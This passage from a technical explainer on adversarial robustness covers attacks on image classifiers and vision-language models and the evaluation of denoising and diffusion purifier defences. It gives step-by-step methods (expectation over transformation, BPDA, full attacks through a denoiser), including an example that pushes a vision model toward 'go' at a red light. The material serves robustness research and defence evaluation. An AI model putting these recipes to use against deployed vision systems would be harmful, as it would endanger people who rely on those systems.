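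4. Return any pixel values outside the legal range to the nearest permitted value, and repeat with fresh transformations.

A change that helps the attack from one angle but hurts it from the others mostly cancels out in the average, so the steps build up a pattern that helps from most angles. In practice, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues replaced the strict limit with a penalty on visible colour differences, which is easier to optimise.

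"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" first tested 1,000 flat ImageNet pictures with random target labels, applying 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, lighting and noise to each. Inception v3 gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time on average. For three-dimensional objects, the paper treated drawing the object on screen as the transformation and optimised the colours on its surface. The average success rate across 200 simulated objects was 83.4%.

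Finally, they had two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, 3D-printed and took 100 photos of each from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photos, gave it another wrong label in 16%, and recognised it in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59%, gave it another wrong label in 31%, and recognised it in 10%. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

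An attack that must survive a wider range of transformations generally needs a larger perturbation, so a defender gains something by forcing the attacker to plan for many of them. Even so, the turtle is enough to answer the question that Lu and colleagues asked in July, at least for classifiers.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested five existing attacks on stop-sign detection, which succeeded about 45% of the time on average against the detector alone. When the detector was part of a complete simulated driving system, none of them made the car run a stop sign at the usual speeds for roads with stop signs. The attacks were weak close to the sign, so the car was already tracking it before the last point at which it could brake. At 30 mph that point is about 15 metres from the sign, and under one attack the detector still found the sign in 90.4%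 of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The result doesn't rule out a new attack optimised for the distances that matter for braking.

### Tests on vision-language models

The same fragility appears in current models that take an image and a question and answer in text. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model, which is given an image of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. When the attacker could alter the whole image, "go" became more likely than "stop" within eight steps of PGD. When the attacker could only add a patch, like a sticker, the attack worked but needed pixel-perfect placement, and changes in lighting or camera noise could also break it. NVIDIA recommends using EOT to address this fragility.

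Image captioning gives better measurements. The attacker picks a target description and alters a photograph of something else so that the model's caption will match the target. A separate language model scores the similarity between the caption and the target from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four open models in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, using attacks transferred from other models. Their own attack, PRAF-Attack, succeeded 88.6% of the time on unprocessed images and 70.1% after JPEG compression. The success rate of an earlier attack, M-Attack, fell from 60.7% to 40.8%. Both attacks used a budget of 16/255.

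The effect of compression varied widely between models. It reduced PRAF-Attack's success from 86.0% to 58.5% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only from 88.6% to 81.2% on LLaVA-1.6-13B.

Wang and colleagues attribute PRAF-Attack's resilience to its design, which matches the broad structure of the target image before its fine detail. They say earlier attacks rely on fragile high-frequency changes. This is plausible, but a good part of PRAF-Attack's advantage comes from its higher starting success rate. It kept 79% of its successes after compression, while a competitor, MPCAttack, kept 83%.

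Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, also tested whether EOT helps. They ran three attacks at 16/255, including their own, called SAGA, on Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. In the EOT versions, the attacker optimised over randomly transformed images on surrogate models, with no access to the targets' weights. Average success rates over the four models were:

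| Attack | Unprocessed | JPEG | JPEG, with EOT | Blur | Blur, with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 39% | 38% | 38% | 35% | 35% |
| FOA-Attack | 40% | 40% | 46% | 36% | 46% |
| SAGA | 50% | 45% | 53% | 41% | 51% |

With EOT, two of the three attacks recovered completely and did slightly better on processed images than their ordinary versions had done on unprocessed ones. M-Attack gained nothing, although Kwak and colleagues write that EOT substantially improves every method. M-Attack had lost little to processing, so it had little to recover. The comparison also omits the EOT versions' success on unprocessed images. If EOT makes attacks transfer better in general, JPEG and blur could still be reducing the attacks' success.

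EOT only partly overcame DPS, a defence designed for vision-language models. It raised SAGA's success rate under DPS from 24% to 37%, still well below the 50% on unprocessed images. The EOT used here was a simple add-on, so the remaining gap is weak evidence that DPS would withstand an attack designed to defeat it.

M-Attack lost about 20 points under JPEG compression in the tests by Wang and colleagues but about one point here, at the same budget. The models differed, and the compression strength may have too. A claim like "JPEG removes a third of attacks" therefore means little without the model, the attack and the compression setting.

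Geometric changes seem to weaken attacks more than changes to pixel values do. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) tried five kinds of processing against its attack on vision-language models, and rotation weakened the attack more than any of the four pixel-level changes. Still, some attacks also cope with geometric changes. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) compared four attacks under rotation, centre cropping, noise and JPEG compression, and the attack it introduced had the highest success rate under every transformation. Its advantage was clearest when the user asked a different question from the one used to build the attack.

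In other tasks, ordinary processing does little to stop attacks. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that JPEG and bit-depth reduction did poorly against attacks on systems that match images with text. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a diffusion model, with no tight limit on how much each pixel can change, to attack robots that act on camera images and written instructions. Under very heavy JPEG compression, these attacks still made one robot model fail 90% of the time and another 100%, compared with 23% and 14% without an attack. Compression removes little of a perturbation that doesn't depend on faint, fine detail.

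### What a fixed attack can tell an evaluator

A high destruction rate supports only the claim that an attacker who didn't expect this processing will usually fail. That can be useful to know, because many attackers may reuse images that someone else made, and an artist who publishes a picture with a protective perturbation can't revise the perturbation when a new way of removing it appears.

Image processing that breaks a fixed attack may not stop an attacker who expects it. The processing removes one particular pattern, and the attacker can choose another. Against JPEG compression, for example, the attacker can put the change into coarser patterns or make it large enough to survive the rounding. The same is true when a defender adds the processing on purpose, as several proposed defences do.

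The rate also depends heavily on which attack the evaluator picks. In the printing experiment at 16/255, the same printer and phone destroyed 12.5% of one attack's examples and 72.2% of another's. The attack that does the most damage to an undefended classifier may also be the easiest to disrupt. Someone testing a denoiser could reasonably choose that attack as the hardest test, and the denoiser would then look good because the attack is fragile.

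A low destruction rate is much more informative than a high one, because an attacker who knows about the denoiser can always use the attack that ignores it. Wang and colleagues also tested their captioning attacks against DiffPure, the diffusion purifier that Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced in 2022. M-Attack's success rate fell from 60.7% to 13.8%, but PRAF-Attack still succeeded 42.7% of the time, even though it had not been optimised against the purifier.

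## Why a small reconstruction error does not show that the attack is gone

Developers also judge a denoiser by its reconstruction error, the distance between its output and the original clean image. When this error is small, what remains of the attack can still have a large effect on the classifier's output. This can happen even with a linear model.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a clean photo of a cat scores 3. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 moves every value by the full amount, in whichever direction lowers the score. The total shift is

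$$10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 31.4$$

which takes the score from 3 to about −28.

A denoiser that removes 90% of the change at every pixel leaves 0.8/255 per pixel, less than one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The squared error falls by 99%, because 0.1² is 0.01. But the score still shifts by 3.14, which takes it just below zero, so the classifier still gets the answer wrong. Rounding the output to whole brightness steps increases the shift to 3.9, because 0.8 rounds up to 1.

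Random noise of the original size would instead move each value up or down by 8/255, independently and with equal probability. Most of the shifts cancel, leaving a typical total of about $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.1 \times 8/255 \approx 0.3$. The noisy image has 100 times the squared error of the denoised one, but the classifier labels it correctly.

If $w$ is the list of weights and $r$ is the denoised image minus the clean one, the shift in the score is

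$$w \cdot r = \|w\| \, \|r\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Reconstruction error measures only $\|r\|$, the length of the leftover change. The attack's success also depends on the angle, and the attacker chose the change to make the angle as damaging as possible. Removing 90% of the change at every pixel shortens it without turning it.

A small enough error would guarantee the right answer. Here $\|w\|$ is 10, so no leftover change with an ℓ2 length below 0.3 can overcome the margin of 3. The denoiser leaves a change of length 0.314, just above that limit. The safe length depends on the classifier and the image, though, and is much harder to compute for a deep network.

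Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on images with random changes as large as the attack's. It still misclassified 86.2% of one-step adversarial examples, only slightly fewer than the 89.4% without this training.

### Error amplification

Liao and colleagues found the same problem with deep networks when they trained two kinds of denoiser for ImageNet photographs. The first was an autoencoder, which squeezes the image through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. The second was a U-Net, which adds side connections that carry fine detail past the narrow layer. Their U-Net estimated the adversarial change instead of rebuilding the whole image. They trained both to minimise the pixel error, $\|x - \hat{x}\|$, where $x$ is the clean image, $\hat{x}$ is the denoised image, and the bars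 stand for the sum of absolute differences.

One experiment compared two denoisers, an autoencoder and a U-Net, on 10,000 images attacked at 16/255 with one-step and four-step gradient sign attacks against the classifier, Inception v3. The attacked images had an average error of 0.0437, and the classifier got 14.4% of them right with no denoiser. The U-Net cut the error by more than 60%, to 0.0164, but accuracy was only 13.8%. The autoencoder cut the error only to 0.0360, yet accuracy rose to 36.7%.

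Other results from the same experiment also suggest that pixel error is a poor guide to accuracy. On clean images, the U-Net's error was 0.0150, almost the same as under attack, yet its accuracy was 75.3%. At 4/255, the autoencoder about doubled the attacked image's distance from the clean image, from 0.0177 to 0.0359, yet raised accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4%. The autoencoder loses a lot of fine detail, which lowers its accuracy on clean images to 58.3% but presumably also removes much of the attack.

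Pixel error was a better guide when the attacks came from a different network. Under attacks transferred from Inception v4 at 16/255, accuracy was 55.7% with the U-Net and 48.8% with the autoencoder. Pixel error therefore has some use for comparing denoisers, but it failed on the attacks that did the most harm.

To see where the damage arose, Liao and colleagues followed the leftover change through the classifier. Let $f_l(x)$ be the output of layer $l$ for image $x$, and let $x_p$ be an altered version of the image. The relative error at that layer is

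$$E_l(x_p, x) = \frac{\|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

A value of 0.1 means that the layer's output has changed by 10% of its usual size. Liao and colleagues averaged this change over 30 attacked images and repeated the measurement with random noise for comparison. For images denoised by the U-Net, the error started small and grew from layer to layer. By the top layer it was much larger than the error from random noise and close to that of attacked images with no denoising. They called this the error amplification effect.

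The linear example suggests why this happens. Each layer computes many weighted sums. If a leftover change lines up with the weights, its effects add up in these sums, while random errors mostly cancel. Thirty images is a small sample, but the accuracy figures for 10,000 images also fit this explanation.

### Training on the classifier's response

Liao and colleagues' remedy was to stop training the denoiser on pixels. They kept the U-Net and replaced the pixel error with the difference in the classifier's response:

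$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|$$

Training adjusts only the denoiser and leaves the classifier unchanged. The resulting high-level representation guided denoiser has three versions. The first matches the features in the classifier's last convolutional layer. The second matches the logits, which are the scores for each class before the classifier converts them to probabilities. The third trains on the classifier's ordinary classification loss, so it needs labelled images, while the other two do not. The table gives the accuracy of all three.

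| Denoiser | Clean images | Attack on the classifier, 4/255 | Attack on the classifier, 16/255 | Transferred attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Autoencoder, trained on pixels | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% | 48.8% |
| U-Net, trained on pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| U-Net, trained on features | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 71.8% |
| U-Net, trained on logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
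| U-Net, trained on labels | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 71.1% |

Changing the training target to the logits, while keeping the same network and training images, raised accuracy at 16/255 from 13.8% to 69.2%. The logit-trained denoiser also helped on classes it had not been trained on. When Liao and colleagues trained it on 750 of the ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250, accuracy at 16/255 was 65.7%, compared with 15.3% without a denoiser.

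The logit-trained U-Net produced images that were further in pixel distance from the clean originals than the attacked images were. Liao and colleagues plotted the change that each denoiser subtracted against the change that the attack had added. The pixel-trained U-Net typically removed only part of the adversarial change, while the logit-trained one typically subtracted more than the attack had added, with a lot of scatter. They concluded that the logit-trained U-Net removes some of the adversarial change and also adds a change of its own that makes the image easier to classify.

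All the attacks in the table were oblivious or transferred. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, later reduced the guided denoiser's accuracy to zero at 4/255. In the table, the label-trained version scores higher under attack at 4/255 than on clean images. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so this attack must have been too weak.

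Error at the top layer is therefore a better measure than pixel error of whether a particular attack succeeded, but it only describes the attacked images that were tested. A denoiser can learn to restore the classifier's response to images with the changes it saw in training and still leave the classifier vulnerable to other changes.

### Good image quality with almost no accuracy

Papers on purifiers often report image quality as well as accuracy. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses squared pixel error in decibels, and each 10-decibel increase means a tenfold reduction in that error. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. *DBLP* (2025) lists PSNR, SSIM and the perceptual measure LPIPS among its evaluation measures. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*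 (2025) uses PSNR, LPIPS and a measure of semantic similarity to argue that its purifier preserves images better than DiffPure.

These are sensible measures of how faithful the picture is, but poor evidence of robustness. In *AdvFilter*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested a denoiser that recomputes each pixel from its neighbours, using a separate filter for every pixel. They trained it to reproduce clean images and attacked the classifier alone, a ResNet-50, with 40 steps of PGD. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 is about 2.6/255.

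| | No attack | Budget 0.001 | Budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR of the denoised image | 32.4 dB | 32.4 dB | 32.1 dB |
| SSIM of the denoised image | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| Accuracy with the denoiser | 92.8% | 48.4% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy without it | 91.3% | 26.8% | 0% |

Accuracy falls from 92.8% to almost zero, while both quality scores barely change. The scores mostly reflect what the denoiser does to any image, attacked or not. When Huang and colleagues trained the same type of denoiser only on stronger attacks, accuracy at 0.01 rose to 52.5%, but clean accuracy fell to 79.1%.

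They also repeated Liao and colleagues' comparison of training targets, using a denoiser that adds a correction to the image. At a budget of 0.001, training on the classifier's response instead of on pixels raised accuracy from 29.5% to 53.2% but lowered PSNR from 31.8 to 30.1 decibels. Filtering the image instead of adding a correction improved both accuracy and quality at most attack strengths. With pixel training at 0.001, filtering gave 48.4% accuracy and 32.4 decibels, compared with 29.5% and 31.8 decibels for adding a correction. Image quality and accuracy can therefore improve together, but an evaluator can't infer one from the other.

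### Diffusion purifiers move images further away

Diffusion purification can move an attacked image further from the clean one. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 8/255, then purified them with 100 steps of added noise and 100 steps of denoising. Purification increased the average ℓ2 distance to the clean image from 1.077 to 3.641 and reduced structural similarity (SSIM) from 0.965 to 0.796. These results contradict the usual account that a diffusion purifier brings the attacked image back towards the clean one. Nie and colleagues, for example, described DiffPure as recovering clean images.

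Two variants that use less randomness gave smaller increases. Skipping the added noise and running only the denoising steps raised the distance from 1.149 to 3.078. DDIM, which denoises without random draws, raised it from 1.080 to 2.810. On ImageNet, with attacks at 4/255, the standard purifier raised the distance from about 3.5 to about 17.7.

The attack has little to do with this increase in distance. Images with random noise of about the same size also moved further from the originals, from a distance of 1.004 to 3.598. Only images that started much further away came closer, such as one set that went from 8.0 to 5.3. The noise added by the defence wipes out fine detail, and the diffusion model then draws new detail that looks plausible but differs from the original.

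Most of the new detail depends on the random draws. When Liu and Wei purified the same image with different draws, the directions in which it moved had an average correlation of only 0.22. When they kept the draws fixed and slightly changed the image, the correlation was 0.93. They estimated that the random draws caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as small changes to the input did. The distance to the clean image therefore mainly measures detail that purification redrew.

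A developer can design a purifier to keep its output close to the original image. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *MANI-Pure* that their purifier gives the images closest to the originals by SSIM and LPIPS. They assume that attacks are mostly in fine detail, so they add more noise to the frequencies where the image is weak. During denoising, the method also copies the strength of the coarse patterns from the attacked input into the output. This helps preserve the picture, but it could also preserve anything an attacker puts into those patterns. The researchers tested the defence with the standard version of AutoAttack and with only ten steps of PGD.

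### Looking like a clean image in general

Perhaps a purified image doesn't need to match its own original, as long as it looks like an ordinary clean image. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) cites as an advantage that the distribution of its purified images is similar to that of the originals. The standard measure of this similarity is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the averages and spread of the features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images, without matching individual images. Lower values mean more similar sets.

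Liu and Wei found that diffusion purification did reduce the FID between attacked and clean images, so there is something to the idea. But FID did not track robustness. The clearest case is the variant that runs only the denoising steps:

| Denoising steps | FID to clean images | Change in CLIP distance | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.192 | −0.046 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.150 | −0.036 | 3.5% |
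| 50 | 0.161 | −0.010 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 0.184 | +0.014 | 34.9% |
| 150 | 0.201 | +0.027 | 43.0% |

The best FID comes with 3.5% robust accuracy and the worst with 43.0%. (Liu and Wei used the same random draws for the attack and the scoring, so the attacker faced a fixed system. They also used a smaller set of features than usual because they had few images, so these FID values aren't comparable with those in other papers.)

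The CLIP column measures a change in meaning, using a model that places images with similar content close together. A negative number means that purification brought the attacked image closer to its clean original. With more denoising steps, the images moved further from their originals in meaning while robust accuracy rose, so the setting with the best CLIP score was the least robust.

### The compression rate

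Distance to the clean image lumps together two effects. Write $f_\xi$ for the purifier with its random draws fixed at $\xi$, and $\eta$ for a change to the clean image $x$. Then

$$f_\xi(x+\eta) - x = \underbrace{\left[f_\xi(x+\eta) - f_\xi(x)\right]}_{\text{what survives of the change}} + \underbrace{\left[f_\xi(x) - x\right]}_{\text{what purifying does anyway}}$$

The purifier would make the second part of this error even if nobody attacked the image. If the classifier still recognises the purified clean image $f_\xi(x)$, that part is harmless. Robustness then depends on the surviving change, and Liu and Wei measure its size relative to the original change:

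$$\text{CR} = \frac{\|f_\xi(x+\eta) - f_\xi(x)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

The compression rate is the size of a change to the input after purification, divided by its size before. A rate of 0.2 means that the purifier shrinks the change to a fifth of its size, so lower is better. In practice, the rate is an average over random changes as large as the attack's budget, so computing it requires no gradients.

When their random draws are fixed, diffusion purifiers pull similar images much closer together. Liu and Wei purified a cloud of slightly altered copies of an image. With fixed draws, the copies' average distance from the cloud's centre shrank from 1.004 to 0.241, and the whole cloud moved to a new place. When the draws varied, the average distance grew to 3.282, because different draws move the images to different places. Most of the shrinking with fixed draws happens during the denoising steps,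 and adding noise contributes only about 10%.

The compression rate tracked robust accuracy, which FID had failed to do. For the variant in the table, the rate fell steadily from 0.461 at 10 steps to 0.177 at 150 steps, while robust accuracy rose from 0.6% to 43.0%. Results for the standard purifier and DDIM lay on roughly the same curve.

Liu and Wei explain the curve with the classifier's own weaknesses. For each image, they searched for the smallest adversarial change that fools the bare classifier. If a purifier has a compression rate of 0.231, an attack at 8/255 should reach the classifier with a strength of about 1.8/255. The predicted robust accuracy is then the share of images that need a larger change than that. With 100 steps, and with the smallest changes measured around the purified clean images, the predictions were:

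| Purifier | Compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Denoising steps only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

This is a good result for a calculation that doesn't involve attacking the purifier, and it ranks the three correctly. It is less precise around a rate of 0.2, where the curve is steep, so a small error in the rate makes a large difference. Liu and Wei also predict 42.2% for the standard purifier on ImageNet, but they couldn't test this because the full attack required too much computation.

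The main weakness of the compression rate is that it is an average over random changes, and an attacker doesn't choose at random. In the linear example, suppose a denoiser erases every change except the part along the classifier's weights. Random noise lies almost entirely in other directions, so the average rate is below 0.01, far better than any purifier in these tests. But the attack lies exactly along the weights, so its full shift of 31.4 gets through.

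Real purifiers also compress some directions more than others. Liu and Wei work through a simplified case in which images follow a Gaussian distribution. One small step of size $h$ multiplies a change by $1 - h/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of clean images in the direction of the change. With $h = 0.005$, a change in a direction with variance 0.01 halves at every step, while one in a direction with variance 1 keeps 99.5% of its size. After five steps, 3% of the first change and 98% of the second remain.

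So purification mostly removes changes that make an image unlike any photograph, and mostly keeps changes that turn one plausible photograph into another. Liu and Wei found a similar pattern in diffusion models. An attacker would want to use the changes that purification keeps. This may be why measured robustness fell below the prediction for two of the three purifiers.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, make several copies of an image with different random noise, purify each copy, and check which output pixels still change with the noise. Stronger purifiers leave fewer of these sensitive pixels, but the sensitive areas of different purifiers overlap. Attacks built through one diffusion purifier at 4/255 succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against other filtering, compression and diffusion purifiers.

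### Using the measurements to diagnose a failure

When a defended classifier gets an attacked image wrong, the evaluator can purify the clean original with the same random draws. If the classifier gets that wrong too, the denoiser has damaged the picture. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS between the original and its purified version help to measure the damage, and they matter most when the task depends on fine detail, such as small print. If the classifier fails only on the purified attacked image, enough of the attack has survived to cause the misclassification. The evaluator can then measure the error at each layer to find where it grows, provided they compare it with the error from random noise of the same size.

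FID can reveal that a purifier's output no longer resembles ordinary photographs, which is likely to hurt clean accuracy, but it can't show whether each image has kept its original subject. In a set with equal numbers of cats and dogs, a purifier that turned every cat into a realistic dog and every dog into a realistic cat could have an excellent FID, and the classifier would get every image wrong. CLIP distance would probably detect that swap. But CLIP is a neural network that adversarial changes can fool, so agreement between two CLIP outputs is weak evidence that the purifier has removed an attack.

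The compression rate is most useful for choosing settings before running an attack that takes a lot of compute. In Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 tests, every purifier with a rate of about 0.3 or more had a robust accuracy of 8.6% or less, so a developer could discard such settings early. A low rate is only useful with good clean accuracy, because a denoiser that returned the same grey square for every input would have a perfect rate of zero. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* reports tests of DiffPure that show this trade-off. Raising the noise setting from 0.2 to 0.3 increased robust accuracy from 40.63% to 48.24%. At 0.4 it fell back to 41.67%, and clean accuracy dropped from 72.85% to 61.71%.

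The evaluator should judge a setting that passes this screening by its compression rate in the direction an attacker would choose. Testing with random noise won't reveal that direction, so the evaluator has to search for it by running an attack through the denoiser and the classifier together.

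## Attacking the denoiser and the classifier together

An attacker who knows about the denoiser can treat it as the first few layers of the classifier. If $g$ is the denoiser and $h$ the classifier, the target is the combined function $h(g(x))$, and the chain rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_x L(h(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\; \nabla_z L(h(z), y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Here $z$ is the denoised image, and the term on the right is the rate at which the loss changes with each value in $z$. The Jacobian matrix $J_g(x)$ contains the rate at which each denoised value changes with each input value. Multiplying by it converts a change to the denoised image that would increase the loss into a change the attacker can make to the original image.

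The denoiser in the linear example removed 90% of the change at every pixel. Its Jacobian is 0.1 times the identity matrix, so it makes the gradient ten times smaller without changing any signs. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the signs, so it takes the same steps as it would without the denoiser.

Real denoisers are less convenient. A full attack goes roughly like this:

1. Write the denoiser and classifier as one program, including any resizing, rounding and random draws.
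2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and check that following it raises the loss.
3. If it doesn't, test the parts separately to find the step that blocks the gradient. Replace that step's derivative with a usable one.
4. If the defence is random, average the gradient over several draws, as in expectation over transformation (EOT).
5. Choose a loss that matches the rule by which the defence reaches its final answer.
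6. Run PGD until more steps stop helping, then use whatever went wrong to revise the derivative or the loss, and try again.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack and adding parts only when it fails, because simple attacks are much easier to debug.

### Denoisers with usable gradients

Plain PGD on the combined system is enough to break some denoisers. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) trained autoencoders to restore attacked handwritten digits and leave clean ones unchanged. Without an autoencoder, their four classifiers got almost every attacked digit wrong. With an autoencoder trained on attacks against the same classifier, the error rate fell to between 2.2% and 2.7%, close to the rate on clean digits.

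Gu and Rigazio then attacked each autoencoder and its classifier as a single network, which was easier to fool than the classifier alone. The average distortion needed to fool a convolutional classifier fell from 0.095 to 0.038, on a scale based on squared pixel changes. For a small fully connected classifier, it fell from 0.084 to 0.049. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder has its own blind spots because it learned to restore pixels without information about the classification task. An autoencoder trained only on random noise had the same weakness. The networks were small, and the attack only approximates the smallest change that would fool them, but the drop was at least 40% for all four classifiers.

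Liao and colleagues trained their high-level representation guided denoiser on the classifier's response, but this did not protect it from attack. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network with no randomness, so Athalye and Carlini could run unmodified PGD through it and the classifier together. This reduced accuracy to zero at a perturbation limit of 4/255. They could also make the system output any label they chose for every image.

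Liao and colleagues wrote that their white-box attacks should be called "oblivious", a term Carlini had helped define. Athalye and Carlini reply that the term was meant only for showing that some defences fail even against an attacker that weak.

Some preprocessing is easier to differentiate than it looks. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined compresses an image over several rounds, keeping only its strongest wave patterns. Its developers claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change up to 55 pixels by any amount. Every operation in the defence is differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues only had to rewrite it in a library that computes gradients automatically. A standard attack then needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model.

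### Three causes of gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a defence's gradients are missing, wrong or too noisy to guide an attack, even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence's design can cause it.

Shattered gradients come from operations that have no useful derivative, such as rounding, or from unstable arithmetic. Unstable arithmetic is easy to introduce by accident. Tramèr and colleagues found a defence whose code applied an exponential-type function, took a logarithm, and later took another logarithm, which made the gradients unreliable. After they removed the unnecessary operations and improved the attack in other ways, accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255 dropped from a reported 57% to under 5%.

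Randomness in a defence makes its gradients stochastic. A gradient computed in one run reflects that run's random draw, and the next draw may require a different change to the input. One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classification. Its developers attacked a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and called an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) with fresh random patterns and reduced accuracy to zero at a perturbation size of about 8/255.

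Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long computations, such as a denoiser that improves the image over many rounds. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds together. If each of 1,000 rounds multiplies the gradient by 0.8, the result is about $10^{-97}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, while a factor of 1.2 per round gives about $10^{79}$, which is too large for 32-bit arithmetic to represent.

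Athalye and colleagues looked for these problems in nine defences presented as robust to white-box attacks at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues' attacks defeated six of them completely and the seventh partially.

### BPDA, step by step

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack defences that cause shattered gradients. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass and uses a differentiable approximation of it on the backward pass.

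Suppose a colour quantisation defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels. On a scale of 0 to 255, the levels are about 36 apart: 0, 36, 73, 109, 146 and so on. Values of 119, 120 and 121 all become 109, so the slope at 120 is zero and PGD has no gradient sign to follow. But an attacker with a budget of 8 can raise the value from 120 to 128, just past the halfway point between two levels. The classifier then receives 146 instead of 109, so the quantiser has amplified a change of 8 to about 36.

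To find changes like this, each step of the attack does the following:

1. Round the current image with the real quantiser and feed the result to the classifier.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded image. This works normally, because the classifier is differentiable.
3. Pretend that rounding did nothing, so that its derivative is 1, and apply the same gradient to the unrounded image.
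4. Move each value by the step size in the direction of the gradient's sign, bring it back within the budget, and repeat.

In symbols, the attacker replaces the Jacobian with the identity matrix:

$$\nabla_x L(h(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(h(z), y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

With a step size of 2, a value that starts at 120 goes through 122, 124 and 126 with no effect on the classifier, and the fourth step takes it over the rounding threshold. A value that starts at 100 never crosses the threshold, because it can only reach 108, which still rounds to 109. Changing that pixel achieves nothing, but it doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others, because an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately.

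The assumption in step 3 is about right on average, although it is wrong for every individual pixel. If pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 8 carries about 22% of them across a threshold, and each of those jumps by about 36. The average change is then 22% of 36, or about 8, the same as with no quantiser. Against the linear classifier with 10,000 pixels, the attack would still shift the score by about 31.

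The real defence must stay in the forward pass, because otherwise the attacker would optimise against images the classifier never receives. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both directions, the attack was ineffective against one defence and many times weaker against another. BPDA also tends to need more steps than ordinary PGD, because each step is slightly inaccurate.

The stand-in can be a function other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, another form of colour quantisation, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump between 0 and 1 with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at about 8/255, where the developers' attack had left 50%. A version that combined the encoding with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%,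 compared with the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached without the encoding. The developers had trained this version against their weak attack, so it wasn't robust to a stronger one.

JPEG also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of wave patterns instead of pixel values. The identity is a workable stand-in for JPEG, but a smoothed version of JPEG works better. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared them on an ImageNet classifier at 4/255. Accuracy was 65.7% under the oblivious attack, 18.7% after ten steps with the identity, and 8.7% after ten steps with smoothed JPEG. With 400 steps, the smoothed version reduced accuracy to 0.3%.

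### Crops, compression, variance minimisation and quilting

Guo and colleagues anticipated attacks through the denoiser, so they favoured random transformations with no usable gradient. They dismissed median filtering, for example, because an attacker can differentiate through it.

They tested five transformations: bit-depth reduction, JPEG, quilting, averaging predictions over 30 random crops, and total variance minimisation. The last discards a random half of the pixels, then reconstructs the image by looking for the smoothest picture that agrees with the rest. The attacker had the classifier's weights but didn't know about the transformation. With classifiers retrained on transformed images, accuracy across four attacks was 41–50% for cropping, 31–48% for variance minimisation and 31–40% for quilting. Accuracy on clean images was between 65% and 70%.

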